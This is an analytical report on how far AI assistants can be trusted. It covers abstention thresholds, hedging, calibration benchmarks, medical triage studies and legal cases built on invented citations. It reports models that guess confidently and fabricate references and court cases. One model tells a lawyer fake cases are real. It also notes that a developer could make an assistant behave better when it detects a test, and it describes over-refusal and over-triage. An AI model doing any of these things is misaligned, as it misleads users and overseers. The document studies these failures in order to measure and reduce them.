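If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and to 90% if it does nine times as much. When someone asks about an appeal deadline, a right answer may only save her a call to the court office, while a wrong one may lose her the case. The harm could then easily be 100 times the good, which puts the threshold at about 99%.

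The rule assumes that silence is harmless. If silence carries a penalty of *s*, the threshold falls to (*c* − *s*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 9 and *s* at 2, the assistant should answer when its confidence reaches 70% instead of 90%. A designer who ignores the penalty for silence will make the assistant withhold answers too often.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten well-known benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer scores the same as silence, so *c* is 0 and a model gets its best score by always guessing. Developers use these scores to choose between training methods and models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why models still present guesses as facts.

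They propose stating the rule in each question's instructions, which would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. This is the same rule as before, with *t* as the threshold. They admit that the chosen thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, since the real harm of an error depends on the user and the task. But when the instructions state the threshold, a model that guesses below it is failing to follow them.

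Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models from 2025 with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple fix, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. With no rule in the prompt, the fix cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a penalty of 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix. When the prompt stated the rule, the fix helped every model at every penalty. It helped slightly with no penalty, because the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

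Without the fix, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so a program that never answered would have scored higher.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its own chance of being right. The model may also fail to apply the rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the threshold had almost no effect, and increasing it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points instead of raising it.

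Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this, because Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right. A model should give an answer that is 80% likely to be right if the threshold is 50%, and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged about 0.04.

Larger models seem to do better. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did, even with no stated threshold. But in an earlier experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A model can evidently use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still apply the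 wrong cutoff.

Training may not easily correct this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train one model to follow any threshold, in which the model's error rate stayed much the same whatever threshold the prompt set. A designer can also use a separate program to withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below the threshold, which guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. However, when Moon adjusted the scores using one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to another set, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than adding the "I abstain" line did.

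An outsider can test whether a model follows a threshold by asking it the same questions at several thresholds. The share of questions it answers shouldn't rise with the threshold, and it shouldn't answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%. One of Moon's models was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions. Passing isn't enough, though, because a model that always abstains would also pass.

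### Hedging as a middle option

An assistant can also answer with a hedge, which is useful if it leads the user to check. Take an invented case in which an error costs 9, checking costs 0.1 and a check catches 80% of errors. An error that the user catches counts as 0, as if the assistant had said nothing. A wrong answer with a hedge therefore costs 1.8 on average, plus the cost of the check. The two kinds of answer are worth:

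- plain: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9
- hedged: p − 1.8(1 − p) − 0.1 = 2.8p − 1.9

The assistant should abstain if *p* is below 1.9/2.8 (about 0.68), because silence is then better than a hedged answer. It should answer plainly if *p* is above 7.1/7.2 (about 0.986), because a plain answer is then better than a hedged one. Between those values, it should hedge.

| Chance of being right | Value of a plain answer | Value of a hedged answer | Best choice |
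|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.00 | −0.22 | Abstain |
| 80% | −1.00 | 0.34 | Hedge |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.76 | Hedge |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.87 | Answer plainly |

The best choice depends on how often the user checks hedged answers and how burdensome checking is. If she never checks, a hedged answer is worth no more than a plain one, and the assistant should abstain below 0.9. If she checks about a third of the time, as people did with first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, it should abstain below about 0.87. If checking an answer reduces its value to her by more than 0.72, hedging is never the best choice.

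The three bands apply beyond these numbers. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that a system with a fallible test that uses few resources can do no better than accepting answers with high scores, rejecting those with low scores and running a stronger check on those in between, provided that the stronger check is worth the resources it uses.

A real assistant will probably struggle with the upper limit, because it would have to tell answers that are 95% likely to be right from those that are 99% likely. When its confidence estimates are that rough, it should lean towards hedging. Hedging an answer that is 99% likely to be right leaves the user worse off by only about 0.03, while stating one that is 95% likely without a hedge leaves her worse off by 0.26. The designer has to restrain this tendency, though, because people may stop checking if nearly every answer has a hedge. The upper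 limit is also hard to test. A tester would need to see more than 200 unhedged answers with no mistakes to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.4%.

### Asking, searching and referring

When a model is uncertain, the best response is sometimes to resolve the uncertainty. Yona and colleagues point out that the cause may be an ambiguous question or a missing fact, and that the model needs to distinguish between them. A question to the user can clear up an ambiguity, and a search may find a missing fact.

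For example, someone might ask for "the deadline for my appeal" without naming the court. If she is equally likely to mean a court that allows 21 days or one that allows 28, no answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the best guess has an expected score of −4. Asking her which court she means raises the expected score to 0.4, even if the answer isn't hedged, assuming that the question raises the chance of a right answer to 95% and that we deduct 0.1 points for the inconvenience to her. Kalai and colleagues note that benchmarks graded right or wrong give no credit for such questions, so developers who train models to do well on them have little reason to encourage asking.

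Yona and colleagues want tests of models that can search to penalise bad decisions about searching and sources, even when the final answer is right. A model would lose marks for looking up something it could have answered correctly without searching, or for accepting a source that contradicted an answer it had good grounds for. Testers could find out what it can answer unaided by first asking the same questions with search turned off.

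In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a small model passes a question to a larger one if its own answer is probably wrong, and the system turns to a human expert as a last step if it is still too uncertain. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives a stricter rule for a system that suggests diagnoses from doctors' notes. The system refers a case for review if its confidence is low, if the recorded symptoms don't support the diagnosis, or if the language of the note makes an error more likely. The symptom check could catch some confident mistakes that a confidence threshold would miss.

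Both designs assume that an expert is available. Someone using an assistant at home may have no expert to ask, or may be referred to a clinic that is closed until Monday. Tests of referral should therefore record where the assistant sends people and whether they could get help there in time.

### What a single figure hides

A risk-coverage curve helps a designer choose a confidence threshold by showing how many errors each threshold would let through and how many answers it would withhold. To draw the curve, a tester lowers the threshold step by step and records coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system is reliably more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, risk stays close to zero until coverage is high.

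Two more invented assistants each get 80 of 100 questions right if they have to answer them all. Assistant X is 100% sure of 40 answers, which are all right, and 67% sure of the other 60, of which 40 are right. Assistant Y is 0% sure of ten answers, which are all wrong, and 89% sure of the other 90, of which 80 are right. Both assistants are calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.75.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
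|---|---|---|
| Risk at 40% coverage | 0% | 11% |
| Risk at 90% coverage | 19% | 11% |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 60 | 70 |
| Score if an error costs 9 | 40 | 0 |

The scores assume that each assistant answers only when its confidence is above the threshold. Y is better for trivia because it can recognise half of its errors. But when an error loses 9 points, Y answers nothing, because it is never more than 89% sure. X can still give the 40 answers it is certain of. None of the three summary figures shows this difference.

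Accuracy alone can be especially misleading. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. A developer can also cut errors just by making a model more cautious, so Yona and colleagues want proof that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate. They also want to see what else the method changes, because training a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about familiar ones.

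Even a full curve applies only to the questions and the grading method used to produce it. Some of Moon's results changed when a simple matching program replaced a language model as the grader, so anyone publishing a curve should state who or what graded the answers.

### A framework for warranted reliance

A curve describes a system's answers as a whole. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask instead whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer. They assume that the system must be accurate and add three conditions.

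The condition that Karnatak and colleagues call epistemic humility requires the system to tell the user when an answer is doubtful and what to do about it, and not to drop the warning just because she asks for reassurance. Epistemic access means that she can see which evidence supports which claim, find out why the system chose that evidence, and challenge the answer. Resistance to epistemic injustice means that the system doesn't give people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, less weight because of who they seem to be. As an example of failure, they cite an audit of three models that ranked job applicants' résumés. The auditors changed only the names, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons by race.

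On this account, a strong result on one condition can't make up for failure on another. Links to sources help little if confident wording gives the user no reason to open them, and a warning doesn't help someone who has no way to check. Karnatak and colleagues therefore want a separate result for each condition, since an average could hide a serious failure.

The framework is easiest to judge when applied to one task. Suppose a tenant who lost in court asks an AI assistant how long he has to appeal. The assistant replies that he probably has 21 days, that the limit depends on which court decided the case, and that he should confirm the date with the court office, and it links to the rule.

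To test humility, a tester could ask "Are you sure?" several times without adding information. The assistant fails if it drops the warning. To test access, she could check whether the link leads to the passage that gives the 21 days, and whether the assistant changes its answer when told that a tribunal decided the case. She would also need to watch some tenants try to confirm the deadline, because a solicitor might easily do what a tenant couldn't. For the last condition, she could ask again under different names, in imperfect English and as a solicitor. The deadline and the advice to confirm it should stay the same.

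These tests are cheap and could reveal faults that an accuracy test would miss. But the framework has no pass marks, such as how many tenants must confirm the date and how quickly. Karnatak and colleagues say they are offering principles rather than a measuring instrument, and that the condition about injustice is the least developed for large-scale use. A regulator or professional body would have to set the standards.

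None of the three conditions rules out disloyalty either. The assistant could meet all of them and still recommend a law firm that pays its developer. Access also seems unnecessary in some cases. A nurse may be justified in relying on a thoroughly tested dose calculator even if she can't inspect how it works. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that the required level of access depends on the context. But if great accuracy can reduce that level almost to nothing, then accuracy can make up for poor access after all.

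They advise making the interface interrupt users more as the risk of relying on an answer rises, which they call calibrated friction. Something like disagreement between sources should trigger the interruption, because a model's stated confidence is often too high. They also describe AVA, an AI system for development research. When its library held about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. Once the library had grown to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that an assistant has to answer most questions before users learn anything from its refusals.

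### Checking each criterion

Loyalty and redress are harder to test than accuracy because they depend on the developer's reasons and records. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that an AI agent should record, for each important choice, what would have led it to choose differently, in a form a third party can test. Suppose the assistant that recommended three hotels in Lisbon records that it would have listed any cheaper hotel with equally good reviews. A tester can add such a hotel to the search results and see whether the assistant lists it. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could also remove a hotel's payment and see whether the hotel drops off the list.

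The assistant might make up the condition to win approval, but a false condition can at least fail the test. Lumbroso supports the idea mainly with personal projects, which the paper presents as illustrations. The same kind of record could help someone seeking redress show what the assistant told her and on what grounds.

No outsider has access to everything needed to check all six criteria below, so different people would have to check different ones. A developer could game any one criterion, so a good result on one is more convincing when results on the others support it.

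| Criterion | Measure | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in scope | Share of right answers to new questions from the intended use, broken down by subject and type of user | Independent testers working with experts in the subject | Train on the test questions, or define the scope to leave out hard cases |
| Discrimination | Risk-coverage curve, and the right answers kept at a fixed error rate | Independent testers, if the assistant reveals its confidence or accepts a threshold | Mix easy and obscure questions, so that the model only has to recognise the topic |
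| Faithful wording | Gap between how sure an answer sounds and how consistently the assistant repeats it | Anyone who can ask the same question many times | Hedge everything moderately, or train the model to repeat its errors |
| Traceable sources | Share of claims that the cited passage supports, and share of users who can confirm this in a reasonable time | Subject experts, and researchers who observe real users | Cite real pages that barely support the claim, or cite sources only for easy claims |
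| Loyalty | Change in the advice when only the developer's gain changes, and how often the assistant agrees with users who are wrong | Independent testers for flattery; auditors with access to contracts and hidden instructions for payments | Make the assistant behave better when it detects a test, or have it leave out rivals without saying anything false |
| Redress | Share of harmed users who get a correction or compensation, and how long it takes | Regulators, courts and consumer organisations | Keep poor records, make complaining difficult, or count only the complaints it accepts |

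## What trustworthy means for medical advice

A patient at home usually can't tell whether an AI assistant's medical advice is right, while a clinician can often check it against an examination, a test result or their training. An assistant might therefore be trustworthy enough for clinicians to rely on but not for patients.

### Patients on their own

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some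 participants talked to one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 45%. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in a little under half of cases.

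| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

Some of the models' knowledge never came up in the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message left out information the model needed. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask. Even more of the models' knowledge came up but was missing from the participants' answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right. Participants then listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

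Better conversations wouldn't have solved everything, because the models alone chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases. That is arguably a more important error than a wrong diagnosis, because a patient can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong with her. The advice also depended on small differences in wording. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. By Pritchard's standard, even the correct answer wasn't safe, because a slightly different message could have produced the wrong one.

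The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now very old. Its participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe her symptoms more fully or think less clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but consider it unclear whether the gains will reach users. They have some reason for doubt, since models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the participants had, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant helps patients therefore has to test it with people.

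### Leading questions and false records

Patients also ask questions that steer an assistant towards a bad answer. In an audit for *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five popular chatbots in February 2025. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic. An answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

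The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the finding that half of the answers were problematic does not give the error rate for ordinary health questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that this approach may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots refused only two questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments. Refusing so rarely would have been fine if they had corrected the misleading questions, but they mostly answered confidently and with few caveats.

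Some newer results are better. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none was potentially harmful, and the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had no such errors. References seem to have improved less. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that ChatGPT-5.2 made up 18% to 50% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is more honest than inventing them but gives the reader nothing to check.

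An assistant can also accept a false claim from a document. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing invented medical information, according to a summary republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The models accepted the false claims 9% of the time when they appeared in casual language, such as a social media post, and 46% of the time when they appeared in clinical notes. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, as saying that AI systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. Larger models generally accepted false claims less often, though with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*.

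It is often sensible to believe a discharge note over a stranger on social media, but the models seem to have responded to the note's style even when its content was wrong. This matters both for patients, who may paste in a hospital letter and ask what it means, and for doctors, who may ask for a summary of a long record. If the record contains a wrong dose, an assistant that repeats it in a tidy summary makes the mistake harder to notice.

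### Do medical models know their limits?

Griot and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. They used MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions that includes some with no correct option and some that nobody could answer from the information given. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint, tested a small older model, GPT-4.1-nano, and the much stronger GPT-5.5 on 1,373 of these questions.

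| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 85% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 91% |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognised that the right answer was missing | 19% | 68% |
| Recognised that a question was unanswerable | 26% | 56% |

Models now have some of this ability, but GPT-5.5 still missed 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. Its AUROC is also within the range that Yona and colleagues found for earlier models. Since the two models differ in size as well as age, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from better training.

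How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also varies across medical specialties. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions across 20 specialties. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models but the fifth best calibrated.

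Exam questions also leave out the uncertainty when a patient hasn't yet said enough. Someone with a chest infection and someone with a blood clot in the lung may send the same first message, so the assistant has to ask for more information.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that offers triage advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether there were obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each version, the system had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

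It under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies with one clearly correct answer, meaning it chose a less urgent option. It also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases. Its advice on borderline cases was more likely to change when friends or family had played down the symptoms, though it nearly always stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. The safeguards were inconsistent too. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 replies to a man with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when his message also included normal test results.

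The 51.6% comes from 33 errors in only 64 responses, which covered just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how a condition is developing.

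Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the figure depends on the form of the test. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six general-purpose models and varied both the wording and the kind of answer they asked for. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. On the same four emergency cases, the results were:

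| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | A letter only | 21% |

The free-text replies that counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day, and none told the patient to wait for weeks or stay at home. For the patient with ketoacidosis who gave only symptoms, a typical reply told him to check his blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The graders had to turn this plan into one of four letters. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text replies made the advice depend on information the model didn't have. A doctor who reviewed a sample judged 20 of 23 replies safe, and she didn't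 agree that the asthma patients had to go to an emergency department.

This makes it hard to treat 51.6% as a general rate of missed emergencies, but the more favourable reading depends on the patient carrying out the plan. "Go if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who owns a meter, feels well enough to use it and knows what counts as high. The Oxford participants had trouble with simpler advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and get scripted answers before its advice is scored. Such tests would assess the models more fairly, but they wouldn't measure whether a frightened person understands the reply.

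Other tests suggest that newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier specialised tools, found overall under-triage rates between 2% and about 17%, and no study in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. Studies define under-triage differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

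### Clinicians who can check

Early evidence on doctors' use of AI was disappointing, even though a clinician can examine the patient and order a test, which ought to make an imperfect assistant safer to use. Bean and colleagues describe one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis. In both studies the AI did better alone than the doctors who used it. These results give some support to Hatherley's prediction that doctors will come under pressure to defer to AI, but they also show that doctors often don't know when to defer.

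In 2025 Korom and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported a better result from nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake, showing a yellow or red alert depending on how serious the mistake seemed. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI's involvement is a reason to replicate the study, but the design avoids several problems that arise when patients use AI themselves. The clinician had already taken the history, alerts appeared only for possible mistakes, and she could check each alert against the patient's condition.

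Errors towards caution also do less harm when the user is a doctor, who can overrule an overcautious suggestion in seconds. A patient who receives the same suggestion may spend the night in a waiting room. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for doctors on triage and found that it tended to err towards caution.

Medical AI still needs real supervision. *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, from Science Media Centre Spain, reports on a *JAMA Network Open* study of 21 models, which found that their reasoning remained limited at the stage of initial diagnosis and concluded that medical use requires very rigorous supervision. A doctor who reads only the assistant's summary of a record can't catch an error that the summary copied from the record.

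### How HealthBench scores caution

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations that it released in 2025. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

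Several groups of conversations in HealthBench test caution directly. In the conversations about uncertainty, a model should ask for missing information if the user could supply it, and hedge if nobody could settle the matter. In the conversations about referral, it should send true emergencies to hospital, give conditional advice when the urgency depends on an unknown fact, and avoid alarming everyone else. HealthBench can therefore reward conditional advice, which a four-letter scale can't record.

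Its weakness is that a reply can make up for a dangerous omission with points earned elsewhere. Suppose the doctors' list for the woman with chest tightness gave 10 points for telling her to ring the emergency number, 6 for explaining that heart pain can feel like a strained muscle, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language. A reply that did everything except tell her to ring would score 15 out of 25, or 60%, though most people would call it a failure. OpenAI also publishes separate results for emergency referral and for the worst of several replies to the same question, which are more useful to a patient than the average. But the benchmark grades only the reply, so it can't show whether anyone would act on it.

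### Information or medical device

Regulators distinguish health information from medical devices partly by who will use the software and whether that person can check it. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its approach to such tools, for example by allowing them to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. A separate exemption covers products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle.

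In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. If it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions, an outside body generally has to assess it before sale.

These rules fit the evidence quite well in principle, since they require more of a product when nobody can check its advice. In practice, as with the AI Act, much depends on what the maker says the product is for. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that millions of people use consumer health assistants for triage, even when the assistants carry a disclaimer that they aren't intended for diagnosis. They suggest that consumer health AI may need safety checks before release, as medical devices do. Otherwise patients, who can't check the advice, may be using a product that no regulator has examined for that purpose.

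Medical device rules wouldn't guarantee good advice either. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that triage products that comply with them can still give different and sometimes conflicting results. Approval would need to include a test on cases like those users bring, with a published rate of missed emergencies.

### One case, step by step

Suppose the sixty-year-old woman writes that her chest feels tight and she has probably pulled a muscle, and asks if it can wait until morning. She has left out most of the information that matters and has already suggested an answer.

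Before asking any questions, the reply should tell her to ring the emergency number now if the tightness is still there, because she may put the phone down and go to sleep. The number also has to be right for her country. In one of the Oxford conversations, a model recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The assistant should then ask whether she has the tightness now, how long it has lasted, whether it has spread to her arm, back, neck or jaw, and whether she is breathless, sweating or feeling sick. A woman who thinks she has pulled a muscle may not mention nausea unless asked. If she reports any of these symptoms, the assistant should repeat the instruction to ring. It still can't rule out a heart attack if she reports none, since some heart attacks don't cause these symptoms.

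The assistant can state plainly that nobody can tell a strained muscle from a heart problem by description alone, and that she needs an examination, a heart tracing (an ECG) and probably a blood test. It should hedge about the cause. A strained muscle may well be the most likely explanation, but the assistant should say so after telling her to get examined, so that she is less likely to take it as permission to wait.

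An assistant can be unsure of the cause and still give clear advice. If missing a heart attack does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital, a patient should go whenever her chance of having one is above about 1%. An assistant that was 95% sure she had strained a muscle should still send her. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a similar approach in a preliminary run, adding an instruction to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient must be seen. With that instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90% of the cases right, the highest score in their paper.

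If she replies that the tightness has gone, the advice for tonight shouldn't change. Under British guidelines, suspected heart pain in the past 12 hours is an emergency when an ECG isn't available, and she doesn't have one at home. The advice also shouldn't change if she adds that her husband thinks it's nothing, because his opinion isn't new evidence about her heart.

A rule that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would be right in her case, but it would also send a healthy student who has spent the day lifting boxes and whose ribs hurt only when she presses on them. Too many such referrals would crowd emergency departments and lead people to ignore the advice. The questions are most useful in cases like the student's, where the answers could safely make the advice less urgent.

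To test the reply, researchers could show it to people of the woman's age and ask what they would do next. They should also reword her message in several ways and count how often the reply omits the instruction to ring. A reply isn't good enough if a panel of doctors approves it but a third of readers would stay in bed rather than ring.

### Which view fits

For patients, the evidence favours defining trustworthiness as meeting set obligations, provided that those obligations cover what happens in the conversation. The Oxford models could identify nearly all the relevant conditions, but their users did no better than people with a search engine. Better self-knowledge would help, but even a perfectly calibrated assistant could tell the woman it was "probably a muscle", and she might still stay at home. She is safer with an assistant that must ask about warning signs, send her to hospital when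 it can't rule out an emergency, and keep to that advice under pressure. Outsiders can test whether an assistant meets each of these duties without settling whether it has motives or what its developer intended.

Yona and colleagues' emphasis on self-knowledge suits clinicians better. A doctor can act on a flag that marks a specific dose or diagnosis as doubtful, and the Nairobi study suggests that rare, well-placed flags reduce mistakes. The doctor also needs to see where a claim came from, because the assistant may be most confident about an error it picked up from a colleague's notes.

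## What trustworthy means for legal work

Some legal advice is easier to check than medical advice, because anyone can look up whether a court ever decided a particular case but not whether a particular woman has strained a muscle. But a tenant's rights, unlike the meaning of chest pain, depend on where he lives, and they may have changed last month. Courts also disagree about some questions and have never answered others, so even an excellent lawyer may only be able to predict what a judge would say.

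A legal answer can therefore be doubtful in three ways: the source it cites may not exist, the source may exist but not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the law has since changed or courts still disagree about it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) pairs similar mistakes with the checks that catch them. A quick search shows whether a case exists, but a lawyer has to read the case carefully to see whether it supports the claim. To find out whether it is still good law, the lawyer can use a citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions have overturned or weakened a case.

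A single confidence figure hides these differences. Suppose an assistant is 98% sure that a case exists, 90% sure that it supports the claim if it exists, and 80% sure that the law is settled if it supports the claim. The chance that all three hold is 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 71%. If the user looks up the case and finds it, the chance rises only to 72%, because most of the doubt is about whether the case supports the claim and whether the law is settled.

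### How invented cases reached the courts

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find cases for an injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, records that they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the lawyers who had cited them stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges named on the fake opinions.

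One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it told him they were. Karnatak and colleagues treat this as a separate failure from inventing the cases. They want an assistant to refuse to confirm claims it can't substantiate and to send users to an authoritative source.

In the best-known English example, a homeless man wanted a council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. His barrister cited a case called *El Gendi*, which the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) found does not exist. The reference number belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates, so checking only that the number existed would not have revealed the mistake. The barrister also misstated a real source, writing that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when the Act says that it "may".

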